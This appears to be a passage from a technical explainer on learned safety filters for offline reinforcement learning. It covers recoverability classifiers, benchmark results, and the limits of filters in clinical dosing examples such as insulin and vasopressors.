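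Wang and Zhang's own filter, from November 2026, is designed to certify that the system can still recover after an action. It starts with the set of states that don't violate a limit. In each round, it removes states from which no action leads safely back into the set. After $k$ rounds, the remaining states are those from which some policy can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps.

With recorded data, a classifier has to approximate this process. It learns to predict whether a recorded step was safe and led to a state in the previous set. Two other networks make the same prediction for individual actions, and an action passes if both scores are at least 0.99. If the policy's choice fails, the filter compares it with nine variations and takes the action with the lowest predicted cost, even if that action would not pass.

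The proof that the learned set contains only recoverable states depends on demanding conditions. Taking a given action in a given state must always lead to the same next state. At the threshold used in the experiments, the classifier must also not overestimate the chance of a safe continuation by 10 percentage points or more in any state it considers, which nobody can check for states missing from the data. The proof covers the sets of states, but not the action networks that make the final decision.

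Wang and Zhang tested the classifier on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where they could calculate which states were recoverable. The classifier wrongly accepted 0.42% of unrecoverable states and wrongly rejected 0.62% of recoverable ones. FISOR accepted no unrecoverable states but rejected 5.52% of recoverable ones. The conditions were favourable, because the data covered 200,000 steps with random steering and many starts near the obstacle, which professional drivers would seldom produce.

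The filtered policies met the cost limit on all 17 DSRL tasks, with average costs of 3–4% of the limit. Their average return was 0.56 on the robot tasks and 0.58 on the driving tasks. However, the underlying policy imitated the best low-cost episodes in the data and probably proposed few unfamiliar actions, so the test doesn't show whether the filter would stop a policy trained to maximise an overestimated value.

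On the robot tasks, always choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost led to higher actual costs than checking recoverability first. This may be because choosing the lowest of ten imperfect predictions at every step favours actions whose costs are underestimated.

### When the filter has the same blind spots

No nurse has tried the 8-unit insulin increase, so its estimated value can be far too high, and a cost critic trained on the same records can greatly underestimate its harm. A learner that searches for high value under a cost limit is then likely to choose that increase. If the critic is instead used only to filter actions at run time, the learner can't exploit the critic's errors during training, but both models may still be wrong about the same action. The critic's estimates, like the value estimates, are also biased when nurses give large increases only to patients who tolerate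 them.

Keswani and colleagues say filtering "reduces, but does not eliminate" violations. Their filter generates several actions, discards those with a positive predicted hazard, and picks the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. Even with a perfect hazard estimate, it can pick a safe action only if one was generated.

A filter can cover some of these gaps if part of it doesn't depend on the records. An engineer can use a reactor's energy balance to calculate how fast it heats up, and a hospital can cap insulin changes at a level its doctors consider safe. The cap works whether or not a learned model flags 8 units as unusual. But a permitted dose can still be dangerous for a particular patient, and the cap can block a large dose that someone urgently needs.

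A filter's safety also depends on what it does after rejecting an action. Keeping the previous insulin rate, for example, is harmless when glucose is steady but dangerous when glucose is falling. For a sepsis patient in shock, withholding a vasopressor could be worse than giving the rejected dose. The designer has to test the policy, the filter and its fallback together in closed loop, because each intervention changes the states in which the policy acts next.
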